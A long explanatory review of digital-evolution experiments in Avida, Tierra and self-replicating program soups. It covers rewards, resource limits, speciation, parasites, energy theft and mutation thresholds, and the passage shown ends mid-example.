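When every task raised merit by the same amount, about half of the tasks spread at a bonus of roughly 20 per cent, and none did at 7.5 per cent or less. Nelson and Sanford conclude that selection in Avida cannot act on such small advantages. Copying errors explain much of this threshold. In their runs, each instruction had a 0.75 per cent chance of changing whenever an organism copied it. A task that depends on ten instructions is lost in about 7 per cent of copies, which cancels a bonus of 7.5 per cent. The threshold would be lower with fewer copying errors, so it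 is weak evidence about organisms that copy their genes more accurately.

Their results also suggest that Avida doesn't need its largest rewards to produce large gains in fitness. When each task only doubled merit, fitness still rose 180-fold on average, about the same as seven or eight doublings. Nelson and Sanford make a sound case against treating the speed of adaptation in Avida as realistic, but it does not undermine the comparison between the environments with and without simpler rewards.

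The starting program matters as well as the rewards. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) tested all 209 billion possible Avida programs of eight instructions, the shortest length at which any can reproduce, and found 914 that could. These fell into two families that copy themselves differently. The researchers evolved ten populations from each of the 914 in the standard environment, and only members of one family ever gained a rewarded task. That family's programs also grew longer, which gave them more room for new code. The runs were a fifth as long as those of 2003, so the other family might have needed more time.

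### Paying for useful steps in another system

An experiment at Google independently tested the role of simpler tasks. The experiment, described in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026), began with 524,288 programs of random bytes. The system repeatedly joined two programs end to end and ran the result, and a program reproduced if its code happened to write itself over its partner. Programs that copied themselves consistently arose.

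Cicala and colleagues divided the programs among 32 areas and gave each area a polynomial to calculate, such as a square or a cube plus some other terms. Programs that gave correct answers were more likely to be picked for the next pairing. When 5 per cent of partners were drawn from anywhere in the world, populations solved many of the harder polynomials. When areas exchanged no programs, populations solved only the simplest kind, in which the input is never squared.

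The researchers then gave the entire population a single polynomial, so that each task had 32 times as many programs working on it. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference. Evidently, rewarding progress toward a hard answer was not enough, and it helped that easier tasks earned rewards elsewhere and their solutions could migrate. This agrees with the 2003 control, though here too the researchers chose a set of related tasks.

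Cicala and colleagues contrast their system with Avida, where a correct answer directly speeds up copying. In their system, a correct answer only gives a program more chances to interact, which don't help a program that can't copy itself. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because an Avida organism that computes without dividing also leaves no offspring, and a program picked for a pairing in Cicala's system also gets a turn on the processor. The larger difference is that Avida's first organism starts with working copying code and a dedicated copy instruction, whereas Cicala's programs have to find a way to copy themselves.

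### Pay for work and an allowance per head

Tierra gives each organism a time slice either for existing or according to how much memory it occupies. Code for adding two numbers would use cycles there without gaining the organism more processor time, so selection would remove it, just as it shortened Ray's organisms when the slicer favoured small size.

In Avida, an organism can get more processor time by performing computations, so extra code can earn back the time it uses. The first organisms to perform EQU in the 2003 experiment had between 49 and 356 instructions, and most were longer than the ancestor's 50. Programs tended to be shorter in the populations where only EQU was rewarded, since code for any other task used processor time without earning more. Tierra and Avida use similar machine languages, and both make organisms compete for processor time, but the rule for sharing that time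 determines whether doing more or being smaller is the better strategy.

Rewarding tasks with processor time can also change how programs copy themselves. In Cicala and colleagues' experiment, the first self-copiers filled all 32 bytes with copying code, which left no room for calculations, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. A more compact copier, which needed only a few bytes, then took over. It also took over when there were no tasks, because mutations damaged it less often, but it did so considerably faster when programs could use the free space for rewarded calculations.

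Avida's private memory rules out most of the survival strategies that evolved in Tierra, such as running a neighbour's code. The answers to Avida's tasks also go unused, and a task counts as useful only because the experimenter rewards it with processor time.

The rewards in the 2003 experiment were also unlimited. Performing NAND doubled an organism's merit no matter how many of the 3,600 organisms performed it, so a type that could perform every task gained nothing by performing only some of them. In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced, the most common program at the end had 83 instructions and performed all nine tasks.

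## What happens in Avida when resources run short?

Avida's rewards were unlimited in the 2003 experiment, but the experimenter can tie each task to a limited resource, which flows in at a steady rate and runs down as organisms use it. When many organisms perform the same task, each receives a smaller reward.

Adami recalls that researchers used Avida only in its single-niche form for the first seven years, because they saw little sense in studying communities before they fully understood the simpler case. Tim Cooper and Charles Ofria were the first to study limited resources in Avida, in 2002, according to Goings's *Natural Niching* (2010). They found that stable communities of several types could evolve when resources were limited, whereas unlimited resources left a single type.

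### A pool that fills and drains

Each task has its own pool of resource, which all the organisms share. In each update, the amount in the pool changes as follows:

**change in the pool = inflow − 1% of the pool − what organisms take**

At Avida's default inflow of 100 units per update, a pool that nobody uses grows until 1 per cent of it equals the inflow, which happens at 10,000 units. Walker (2012), in *The Evolution of Digital Communities Under Limited Resources*, describes how organisms draw on it. An organism that performs the task takes 0.25 per cent of the pool, up to a maximum of one unit, so it gets the full unit as long as the pool holds at least 400. The reward depends on how much it took:

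**merit is multiplied by 2^(n × units taken)**

Here n is again the task's minimum number of *nand* steps, so a full unit gives the same rewards as in 2003. A tenth of a unit gives a factor of only 1.07 instead of 2 for NAND, and 1.41 instead of 32 for EQU.

### Why a rare type gains more

Goings worked through a case with 1,000 organisms. Most of them perform a task that doubles their merit no matter how many others do it. A few perform a second task instead, which draws on a limited resource with an inflow of 100 units per update. A generation lasts about one update, so the organisms that use the resource have roughly 100 units to share in each generation. With n equal to 1, their rewards work out like this:

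| Organisms using the resource | Units for each | Their merit is multiplied by | Everyone else's is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 80 | 1.25 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.07 | 2 |

Organisms that use the resource reproduce faster than the rest when there are fewer than 100 of them, so their number rises, and more slowly when there are more than 100, so it falls. The two types can therefore coexist, with about a tenth of the population living on the limited resource. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection, meaning that a type's fitness falls as the type becomes more common.

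The first organism to use a new resource also has access to a stock that has built up unused. Goings let the pool fill for 200 updates and then added five organisms that could use it. When each could take an unlimited amount, the first few emptied the pool immediately. After that, only the inflow was left to share, so their number rose to 100 and stayed there. When each could take at most two units, the stock lasted longer and gave every newcomer the same amount, however many there were. The number of users overshot 100 and dropped back once the stock ran out.

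### From one ancestor to several species

Adaptive radiation occurs when one ancestral type gives rise to several that live in different ways, as with the Galápagos finches. In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004), Chow, Wilke and colleagues tested whether limited resources alone could cause it. In nature, habitats with moderate resources often have the most species. Several explanations of this pattern rely on predators or on differences between parts of a habitat.

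Chow and colleagues ran Avida without predators or parasites, and each newborn replaced an organism chosen at random from the whole population, so no type could survive by occupying its own area. Nine resources, one for each of Avida's nine tasks, flowed in at the same rate and were worth the same per unit. The researchers tried seven inflow rates, from 0.1 to 100,000 units per update, with 25 populations at each. Every population had 3,000 organisms and started from an ancestor that could copy itself but perform no tasks.

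Chow and colleagues counted species using family trees, because the digital organisms in these runs do not mate and the usual test of whether two organisms can breed together does not apply. They measured the distance between two organisms by tracing both back to their latest common ancestor and counting the changed programs along the way. A clustering program then divided the population into groups of close relatives, adding groups until the total distance within them fell below a cutoff.

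Chow (2005), in *Speciation in Digital Organisms*, explains that the researchers ran 50 populations with unlimited resources, where they expected one species, and set the cutoff so that about three quarters of such populations would count as one. The method therefore sometimes finds two species where there is probably only one, and an average slightly above one means little. Stricter and looser cutoffs gave different counts but the same overall pattern.

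After 400,000 updates, populations with an inflow of 10 had the most species, about 3.5 on average. Inflows of 100 and 1,000 gave about three, and the lowest and highest inflows gave far fewer. The largest number of species in any population was six. When Chow ran the populations with an inflow of 10 for twice as long, the average stayed at about 3.5.

In one population that ended with four species, the first line branched off after about 70,000 updates and the others had separated by 110,000. By 130,000, each species had settled on a different set of resources, and these sets did not change again. Some resources appeared in more than one set.

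Chow also tested whether the result depended on starting with an ancestor that could perform none of the tasks. Another 25 populations at each inflow rate started from evolved organisms that could perform all nine. Their descendants lost some of these abilities and became specialists, and the number of species again peaked at intermediate inflows.

### Too little to live on, too much to compete for

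At the lowest resource inflows, performing a task uses more processor time than it earns. Every organism in these experiments receives a basic allowance of processor time that doesn't depend on tasks. The organisms that took over lived on this allowance alone, as their ancestor had.

At the highest inflows, resources were barely depleted, so rare types lost their advantage. The simplest tasks could then support the whole population. Because all tasks gave equal rewards, organisms gained nothing from the code for harder ones, and the fastest copier took over.

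Walker found that competition for resources had effectively disappeared at inflows of 1,000 units per update and above, while diversity was highest near an inflow of 10. The experiments used 3,600 organisms, gave larger rewards for harder tasks and rewarded each task once per lifetime. A typical run had about 27,500 generations in 100,000 updates, or about 3.6 updates per generation. At an inflow of 1, each resource therefore supplied about 3.6 units per generation, enough to reward about four organisms in full. At an inflow of 1,000, it supplied about 3,600 units, or a full unit for every organism.

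At high resource inflows, a fast copier that performed few tasks won in Chow and colleagues' experiment, while a generalist that performed every task won in Walker's unlimited environment, where harder tasks earned larger rewards. Neither environment supported a lasting community.

The decline in the number of types at low inflows is less general than the one at high inflows. *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes* reports a simulation in which abundant resources also left about one type, but the number of types kept rising as resources became scarcer. The difference is probably due to Avida's basic allowance, which lets organisms stop doing tasks when the rewards are small, whereas the fitness of organisms in the other simulation came only from the resources they consumed.

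### Removing types and letting them return

Several species might coexist in a population only because none has had time to exclude the others. Chow tested this on a community of six species from a population with a resource inflow of 1,000. In each of six trials, a different species started out rare and the other five common, with mutation switched off. Every species increased when rare, and all six trials ended with the same proportions of each species. If the species had only been slow to exclude one another, the rare ones should sometimes have died out.

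The six species divided the resources unevenly. One used a single resource, and another used five. Each was the heaviest user of at least one resource, so when a species became rare, its main resource built up and it could recover.

Chow then introduced foreign species into settled communities, in 350 trials across the seven inflow rates. To predict the outcome, Chow listed how often each species performed each of the nine tasks, treated each list as an arrow in nine-dimensional space, and measured the angle between two species' arrows. The angle is 0 degrees for species that use the same resources in the same proportions and 90 degrees for species that share none. If one species uses resources 1 and 2 equally and another uses 2 and 3 equally, the angle is 60 degrees. Species that had evolved together were mostly close to 90 degrees apart.

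The foreign species sometimes joined the community, sometimes died out, and sometimes eliminated a native. No more than one species died out in any trial. The native at the smallest angle to the invader was the most likely to die out, as competitive exclusion predicts. The angle was less useful for predicting when the invader would die out, since an invader may compete with several natives at once.

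Walker also made whole evolved communities compete by putting pairs of them into the same world, and repeated contests gave consistent results. The communities could almost be ranked in a single order from strongest to weakest, whereas Core War strategies beat one another in a circle, as in stone, paper, scissors. More diverse communities tended to do better, and communities of generalists tended to do worse. But diversity, specialisation and efficient use of resources together explained at most 35 per cent of the variation in success.

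### Communities that recover but do not stay the same

Olson, Mirmomeni and colleagues (2013) asked in *Evolved digital ecosystems* whether a community's history determines how many species it has. They used Chow and colleagues' set-up at an inflow of 10 and ran 100 populations per treatment for a million updates. Halfway through, they killed all but a random sample of the organisms, ranging in size from 500 down to one.

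Undisturbed populations ended with 3.55 species on average. The number was not significantly different in the disturbed populations, even in those that restarted from a single organism and had to evolve every other species again. The populations also went back to using the nine resources in nearly the same proportions. The supply of resources therefore seems to determine the number of species far more than a population's history does.

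It did not determine which species there were. Olson and colleagues measured the difference between two communities by matching their species as closely as possible and adding up the differences in resource use. Between the halfway point and the end, communities left alone changed by 2.07 on this scale, and communities cut to one organism changed by about the same amount, 1.93. The researchers call this a dynamic steady state, in which the number of species stays roughly constant while the species themselves keep changing.

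Equal rewards may have encouraged this drift. All nine resources were worth the same, so a species lost nothing by switching from one to another that was equally plentiful. Olson and colleagues suggested repeating the experiment with resources of different value.

The number of species also stayed well below nine, the most that competitive exclusion allows on nine resources. Chow attributes this to some tasks needing only a few extra instructions. A species that can add NAND this easily may benefit from performing it even when many organisms already do. Species that use several resources leave fewer niches for new species.

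### Scarcity and the evolution of EQU

Limited resources also made EQU, Avida's hardest task, more likely to evolve. In Walker's experiments, it evolved in 67 of 200 populations when resources were unlimited and in 167 of 200 when each resource had an inflow of 100.

Walker's results only partly support the explanation that a more varied population tries out more kinds of program, because diversity peaked near an inflow of 10 and EQU evolved most often at 100. Walker also ran populations in which the software detected nearly every mutation that would have produced EQU and replaced it with another. EQU never spread in these populations, so the number of replacements measured how often a population came within one mutation of it. The median was 28.6 replacements per 1,000 updates at an inflow of 100, 3.6 with unlimited resources and 2.9 at an inflow of 10. Organisms in the most diverse populations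 each performed few tasks, so they had less code from which to build EQU.

Scarcity also reduces the merit an organism loses when it exchanges an old ability for a new one. In one of Walker's populations with unlimited resources, the mutation that produced EQU destroyed NOT and NOR. Merit didn't change, because NOT and NOR together multiplied it by 2 × 16, or 32, the same as EQU. If NOT and NOR were instead so common that each supplied a tenth of a unit, while the pool for EQU was untouched, the organism would lose a factor of about 1.4 and gain a factor of 32, so its merit would rise about 23-fold. Walker found strong evidence that these smaller losses were one cause of the higher success rate.

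### When types depend on one another

With unlimited rewards, Avida's populations tend to end with a single species, even though there are nine tasks to perform. Two species may coexist for a time, but usually one is replacing the other. Limited resources can maintain a community if the supply is moderate and organisms have more than one way to gain rewards. Outside these experiments, the rule that one resource leaves only one surviving type has exceptions, which arise when types affect each other in some way besides using up the same supply.

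Chow and colleagues note one exception in bacteria. *E. coli* can split into several lasting types in a well-mixed liquid with a single limiting sugar, because some types live on substances that others release. This waste is a second resource, and its supply depends on the number of producers. Similarly, an experimenter using Avida can specify that a task releases a by-product, which could supply the resource pool for another task. Organisms performing the second task would then depend on those performing the first. Chow's environments had no by-products, so the species in them affected one another only by competing.

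Two types can also help each other directly. Pachepsky, Taylor and Jones (2002), in *Mutualism Promotes Diversity and Stability in a Simple Artificial Ecosystem*, modelled organisms that competed for space and resources. One or a few types dominated from the start. When the researchers allowed pairs of types to stimulate each other's growth, the community became more diverse and more stable, since a type gains nothing by crowding out a partner it needs.

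Predators can have the same effect if they hold back whichever competitor is ahead. *Increase and Maintenance of Community Diversity by Positive Frequency-dependent Predation* reports experiments that added predators to Tierra with mutation switched off. Predators that concentrated on the most common prey kept several competing prey types alive. Predators that took each type in proportion to its numbers did not have this effect, presumably because they left the faster copier's advantage intact. Ray's parasite 45aaa was more like these unselective predators, which is another reason to suspect that it only slowed the competition among Tierra's hosts.

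## Are parasites inevitable among self-copying programs?

Parasites appear readily in Tierra, where programs can run each other's code, but not in standard Avida, where each organism can run only its own. Williams (2015), in *Programs as Polypeptides*, compares Tierra to one big box and Avida to many little ones. Keeping programs apart can therefore keep parasites out, but that leaves open what happens when programs can reach one another.

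### Parasites added to Avida

According to Spirov's *Co-evolution of replicators and their parasites* (2023), Zaman and colleagues added support for parasites to Avida in 2011. An Avida parasite lives inside a host and runs on processor cycles taken from it. It has its own copying code and spreads by trying to inject its copies into other hosts. Ray's first parasite, by contrast, used its own processor time to run a host's copying code.

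*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) used these parasites to test whether an enemy can lead hosts to evolve harder computations. A parasite could infect a host only if they performed at least one logical task in common, though their code for it could differ. Hosts had to perform tasks to obtain resources, but each task also exposed them to parasites that performed the same one.

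All nine tasks drew on a single resource, and harder tasks brought no greater reward than easy ones. Hosts and parasites both started with NOT, one of the two simplest tasks. After 2,000 updates the researchers added 400 parasites to a host population that could grow to 14,400. An infected host lost 80 per cent of its cycles. Each run lasted 500,000 updates, and each main treatment had 50 runs.

The researchers measured a host's complexity by the minimum number of *nand* steps in the hardest task it performed. The results depended on how the parasites behaved:

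| Parasites in the experiment | Complexity of the hosts |
|---|---|
| None | Rose a little; EQU evolved in 0 of 50 populations |
| Evolving alongside the hosts | Highest; EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations |
| Removed halfway through | Between the first two |
| Kept at a fixed mixture of types, saved from an earlier run | Between the first two |
| Changing as they had in an earlier run, whatever the hosts now did | Between the first two |
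| One host type and one parasite type at a time, each in turn replaced by a mutant that overcame the other | No different from having no parasites |

A host that performs NOT would gain by switching to another task, but this doesn't explain why hosts kept evolving harder tasks. In most runs the first new task was NAND, which is as simple as NOT, and hosts could have kept switching between the two. Zaman and colleagues explain the continued rise in complexity by the parasites' "memory" of earlier hosts. Individual parasites often performed four or five tasks, while most hosts performed one. A host that returned to an old task would therefore meet parasites that could still infect it. To escape, it had to evolve a task that few parasites performed, which was usually a harder one.

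The last row of the table supports this explanation. When only one parasite type was present at a time, there was no variety to preserve the old abilities, and the effect disappeared. The fixed and replayed parasites were varied but could not respond to the current hosts, and they produced only part of the effect.

Coevolution also changed how easily hosts could adapt. Single mutations that swapped one task for another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. The parasites died out in 12 of the 50 runs, nearly always after the hosts had evolved XOR or EQU.

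These experiments show how parasites affect a population, but not whether parasites would arise on their own, because the researchers introduced them. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*, a later Avida study, notes that free-living organisms in Avida cannot evolve into parasites, or parasites into free-living organisms.

### Why skipping part of the work pays

Suppose that a host needs C cycles to make a copy. A parasite skips some of the work and needs only c cycles, but it has to find a host, and it succeeds in a fraction h of its attempts. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, and all programs get equal time slices, then:

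**copies per cycle = 1 ÷ C for the host, and h ÷ c for the parasite**

The parasite gains on the host whenever h is greater than c ÷ C, which is about 0.58 for Ray's 45aaa and its host, the ancestor. The parasite's share therefore grows as long as it finds a host in more than 58 per cent of its attempts, which is easy in a soup full of ancestors. If each program's time slice is proportional to its length, the parasite has no advantage, however common its hosts are.

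Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017), in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, make a more general argument. They imagine a molecule that carries instructions for a copying machine and a signal by which the machine recognises what to copy. If a copying error deletes some of the instructions but leaves the signal intact, the machine still copies the molecule, and does so faster because it is shorter. Spiegelman's test-tube experiments with RNA produced this kind of shrinking. Viroids, small RNAs that cause disease in plants, have no genes for a copying machine and rely entirely on their host's.

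A molecule could protect itself if the machine checked the whole sequence before copying it. But the check uses resources and brings no benefit while there are no parasites. Variants with a shorter check would copy themselves with fewer resources and take over, and then parasites could evolve again.

### How much defence is enough

Koonin and colleagues put the argument into equations. Let R be the number of hosts (self-copying molecules), P the number of parasites, and S the share of resources still unused. Parasites copy q times as fast as hosts, and both decay at the same rate d. The hosts' defence has strength e, and a sets how much it slows the hosts themselves:

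**rate of change of R = R²S ÷ (1 + ae) − dR**

**rate of change of P = qPRS ÷ (1 + e) − dP**

Before any parasites arrive, the number of hosts is steady, so the first line equals zero and RS = d(1 + ae). Putting this into the second line shows that a few newly arrived parasites will decline only if:

**(1 + e) ÷ (1 + ae) > q**

With no defence, e is zero and the left side is 1, so any parasite that copies faster than its host can invade. If a parasite has q = 1.7, about the advantage that 45aaa has over the ancestor, and the defence has a = 0.1, the hosts need e to be at least 0.84 to keep it out. That slows their own copying by about 8 per cent. The left side can never exceed 1 ÷ a. If a were 0.6, that limit would be 1.67, which is less than q, so no defence could keep this parasite out.

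An effective defence that slows copying only slightly can therefore protect a population for a while. But once the parasites are gone, hosts that lose the defence spread, because they copy themselves 8 per cent faster. Koonin and colleagues conclude that a parasite-free state cannot last.

Eric van Nimwegen, who reviewed the paper for the journal, accepted the evolutionary reasoning but objected that the paper came close to claiming a mathematical proof. He doubted that anyone could imagine every possible kind of replicator. He also thought the paper's thermodynamic arguments, which derive the burden of defence from the energy needed to erase information, were irrelevant. Koonin and colleagues replied that they were not claiming such universality, but they kept the thermodynamic arguments.

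The algebra requires only that defence place some burden on the organism, whatever the physics. Standard Avida also provides a concrete example in support of van Nimwegen's doubt about universality. Its virtual machine stops organisms from running each other's code. This protection places no burden on the organisms, and no mutation can remove it, so the cycle of losing and regaining defences never starts. Molecules in a test tube have no such outside protection.

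### Why parasites do not always destroy their hosts

In Koonin and colleagues' model, undefended hosts that mix freely with parasites die out, and the parasites die out with them. A host molecule cannot copy itself and has to meet another that acts as the copying machine, which is why the first equation contains R². When hosts become scarce, their copying therefore slows as much as the parasites' does, so the parasites keep their advantage until too few hosts remain to replace those lost to decay.

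Tierra's ancestor copies itself without help, so its population can recover once parasites run short of hosts. Avida's hosts also copy themselves. Parasites survived to the end in 38 of the 50 runs by Zaman and colleagues, although those populations were well mixed.

Berezovskaya, Karev and colleagues (2018), in *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts*, looked for conditions under which hosts and parasites both survive in a well-mixed world. According to Spirov's summary, they can coexist stably if only the supply of hosts limits the parasites, so that parasites do not also compete with hosts for general resources. Avida's parasites come close to meeting this condition because they live inside their hosts and take up no places of their own.

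When hosts do depend on one another, separation in space can save them. Spirov describes experiments that Hickinbotham and colleagues published in 2021 with Stringmol, a system of short programs that copy other programs but not themselves. In earlier runs, where the programs mixed freely, fast-copying parasites soon drove everything extinct. Hickinbotham and colleagues gave the programs positions in space. Many runs still died out early, but in those that lasted, hosts and parasites formed moving waves, and evolution continued for a long time. Parasites can then exhaust the hosts in one place while other hosts survive elsewhere.

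The Stringmol hosts evolved several defences. They became shorter, slowed down copying so that parasites gained less from being short, and developed ways of telling their own copies from parasites. In some runs these defences made parasites rare. The hosts then lost their defences and became simpler, and new parasites appeared, as Koonin and colleagues' argument implies. New parasites kept arising from mutated hosts and seldom descended from earlier parasites, so killing every parasite would not have protected the hosts for long.

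Compartments can protect hosts even better. *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* reports a simulation of primitive cells, each holding a set of genes that help it grow. Parasitic genes that copied 50 per cent faster made up a quarter of all gene copies at the start. Their share began to fall in the second generation, and they had practically vanished after about 16. When a cell divides, some daughters get fewer parasites by chance. Those daughters grow and divide faster, which outweighs the parasites' copying advantage inside each cell.

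### Copiers that arise from random code

Tierra and Avida start with a hand-written program that copies itself. In the Google experiments reported in *Computational Life*, copiers had to arise by themselves, so the experiments test whether parasites appear wherever copying begins. The main experiments used 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes. In each epoch, or round, the system joined random pairs of programs and ran them, much as in Cicala and colleagues' later experiment. Two of the language's ten instructions copy a byte from one place to another, so a program can overwrite its partner with itself, though nothing rewards it for doing so.

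Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. They also arose in other languages, including the machine code of the Z80, a real processor. They did not arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, where the shortest copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. Nor did they arise in a variant that allowed a 25-byte copier. Hand-written copiers spread easily in both, so the obstacle was getting a first copier to arise.

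*Computational Life* attributes the first copiers mainly to programs rewriting one another. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), from the same Google group, gives a different account. The researchers used a test that detects copiers directly to count how many programs had to be tried before one appeared. It took about 5 million programs in the soup, 29 million when the programs were purely random, and only 450,000 when they were random but about half their bytes were instructions. Random variation therefore finds copiers at least as well as interaction does, if the random bytes come from a suitable mixture. A copier still needs interaction to spread.

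Neither study reports parasites. In the Z80 soups, several kinds of copier coexisted, some competing and others forming what *Computational Life* calls symbiotic ecosystems. In another version, all the code lay on one shared tape, and a typical copier reproduced the front part of its neighbour's code instead of its own. It depended on having similar neighbours, as Tierra's social organisms did, but did them no obvious harm.

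These studies may have missed some parasites. Knierim and colleagues tested each program by running it beside random noise, so a program that needs a host's code would fail. Cicala and colleagues, who also rewarded calculations in their Z80 soup, examined mainly the dominant copiers. They found that programs unable to copy themselves were always eventually overwritten, even when they solved their task.

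The design probably matters more than the methods. Execution can run on from the first program of a pair into the second, so a program without copying code could in principle be copied by its partner's. But every program in a soup has the same length, so leaving out the copying code does not make a program quicker to copy. In the earlier algebra, c equals C, so a program that sometimes fails to find a host cannot gain. In Cicala and colleagues' soup, a program without copying code would have more room for calculations, but the compact copiers already had most of that room.

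### Theft among programs with limited energy

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) let programs in a soup of this kind gain by taking energy from others. They used 16,384 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes. Each program has its own processor and receives 24 units of energy per epoch, and each instruction uses one unit. The two programs in a pair run at the same time, and the one with more energy executes more often. An instruction called STEAL takes energy from the partner, but only 80 per cent of it reaches the program that executes the instruction.

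Jha and colleagues call programs that don't steal cooperators, although these also reproduce by overwriting their partners. If copying costs 11 units and a thief takes 16, one encounter changes a program's energy as follows:

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Program does not steal** | +13 | −3 |
| **Program steals** | +25.8 | +9.8 |

A program does better by stealing than by cooperating, whatever its partner does, but two thieves end up with less than two cooperators. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In standard models of it, where partners meet at random and remember nothing, everyone usually ends up stealing.

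Stealing stayed rare in this soup, and Jha and colleagues suggest starvation as one reason. Two programs together receive 48 units of energy, and copying takes at least 11 steps. A thief that takes 16 units at every step destroys 3.2 of them and spends one more on the instruction, so 11 steps use 46.2 units and it can just finish. At 32 units per theft, 11 steps would use 81.4 units, so both programs run out of energy before the copy is complete. In a test without mutation, stealing fell sharply between thefts of 16 and 32 units.

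Starvation can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, the researchers made STEAL easier to evolve and tried thefts of 4 to 64 units at four levels of efficiency. Thieves made up between 8 and 31 per cent of the population, depending on the size of the theft. At 64 units they still averaged 30 per cent, although stealing at every step should have starved them at three of the four efficiencies. Programs could avoid starving by stealing only now and then. Thieves also didn't become more common when stealing wasted less energy.

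A simpler model by the same team suggests that the outcome depends on the order of events. If programs interact first and their energy afterwards decides which of them reproduces, thieves win with the energy they have just stolen, and they take over. If their energy before the interaction decides it, stealing doesn't help in that encounter, and cooperators take over. When the order itself could evolve, cooperators won as long as mutual theft did not add energy to the system.

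The low level of theft also depended on the rules for running programs. In one variant, the program with more energy always ran first and each theft took 16 units of energy. Stealing then spread through a large part of the population. In another variant, without STEAL, each operation used energy from the program whose memory it used. Programs evolved to run their copying operations from the partner's memory, which used up the partner's energy. Jha and colleagues call this mutualistic because the programs depend on one another, but each program is also using another's energy to reproduce. This behaviour lasted almost only where programs kept meeting the same neighbours.

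Freeloaders therefore appeared in this system and usually persisted as a minority. They resemble Avida's parasites more than Ray's first parasites, because they take what another program needs to run but do their own copying.

### When to expect parasites

Parasites are not inevitable, because a designer can prevent programs from accessing one another. Where programs can use each other's code, cycles or energy, parasites should appear if this lets them reproduce faster or with fewer resources, and if a few mutations can produce them. Tierra met these conditions when every program received an equal slice of processor time, and a single flipped bit could turn a host into a parasite. Parasites lose much or all of their advantage when all programs have the same length or when slices grow in proportion to length.

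Hosts must also be common enough for parasites to find. Parasites do best in a dense population of nearly identical hosts, because a method that exploits one host works on almost all of them. Resistance can clear such a population of parasites for a time, but if it reduces the hosts' fitness at all, it tends to disappear once the parasites are gone.

The damage parasites do depends on how their hosts reproduce. Hosts that need one another's help to reproduce are at risk of extinction if any individual can interact with any other, and they need to be spread out in space or separated into compartments to survive. Hosts that copy themselves can recover from low numbers, so they and their parasites are both likely to persist.

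## How do copying errors decide what can evolve, in short programs and in language models?

The parasites, defences and rewarded computations of the earlier experiments began as changes in a program's code, and most of those changes were copying errors. The error rate therefore limits what a population can evolve. Ray notes that a Tierra run with no mutation at the outset would not evolve. Too many errors are as bad, because most changes to a working program harm it, and its descendants inherit the damage.

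### How many errors a type can survive

Suppose that every instruction has the same small chance of changing when an organism copies it. Then:

**share of exact copies = (1 − error rate per instruction)^length**

If each instruction has a 1 per cent chance of being miscopied, a program of 80 instructions copies itself exactly 45 per cent of the time, and one of 40 instructions 67 per cent. Longer programs therefore need more accurate copying, which is why Ray suspected the mutation rate when two of his communities died out soon after their programs had grown much longer.

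The share a type needs depends on its competitors, which include its own mutants. If a type copies s times as fast as its mutants, and the mutants never change back, it keeps its place only if:

**s × share of exact copies > 1**

A type that copies twice as fast as its mutants must make exact copies of itself more than half the time. Otherwise it produces exact copies more slowly than the mutants reproduce, and it disappears while the mutants live on. The mutation rate at which this happens is the error threshold. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, distinguish it from the extinction threshold, at which so many mutations are lethal that the whole population dies.

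Ray tested eight mutation rates in Tierra, each half the one before, in runs of 500 million cycles that favoured small programs. He measured the rate as the share of organisms that a mutation hits in each generation, and Ray (1995), in *Evolutionary Optimization*, reports these results:

| Organisms hit per generation | What happened |
|---|---|
| All, or one in two | Programs fell apart and the community often died out, though some runs survived |
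| One in four | Programs shrank fastest, with no risk of extinction |
| One in eight or one in 16 | Programs shrank more slowly, and the greatest variety of sizes coexisted for the longest time |
| One in 32, 64 or 128 | Programs shrank more slowly still |

Programs improved fastest at a mutation rate only half of one that could destroy them. The richest communities needed a somewhat lower rate. Ray took varied sizes as a sign of a rich ecology because the smaller organisms were mostly various kinds of parasites.

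### Errors that programs make by themselves

The simulator adds copying errors, but a program can also miscopy itself because of how its code works. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, searched 3 billion random Avida programs and found 170 that could reproduce. When they switched mutation off, the six programs of eight instructions copied themselves exactly. The 164 programs of 15 or 30 instructions did not, and most of their offspring were shorter than the parent.

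Part of this came from Avida's settings, which allowed offspring to differ in length. When the same researchers fixed the length at 15 in *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators*, they found 75 programs that could reproduce, of which 22 made exact copies. Each of the other 53 made the same mistakes every time, but their offspring could still reproduce and eventually gave rise to an exact copier. Evolution can therefore begin before a program can copy itself accurately.

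Variation also doesn't help if none of the variants work better. LaBar and colleagues let each of the 170 programs evolve for 1,000 generations in an environment that rewarded only fast copying. Most more than doubled their fitness, but about 3 per cent did not, and the researchers call these evolutionarily sterile.

### Survival of the flattest

A lineage can cope with a high mutation rate if its programs still work after most mutations. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) tested whether this robustness could matter more than copying speed. They started two Avida populations from each of 40 ancestors and gave one population in each pair four times the mutation rate of the other, keeping all other conditions the same. After 1,000 generations, programs in the low-mutation populations tended to copy themselves faster. In 12 of the 40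 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart, and in two of these pairs more than ten times as fast.

The researchers then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster program won at low rates in every pair, and the slower one drove it extinct at high rates.

Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, explain the result with a simple example in which every mutation is either harmless or lethal. One mutation in ten is harmless for type A and one in five for type B, but A copies itself 1.5 times as fast. Multiplying each type's speed by the share of its copies that work gives these results:

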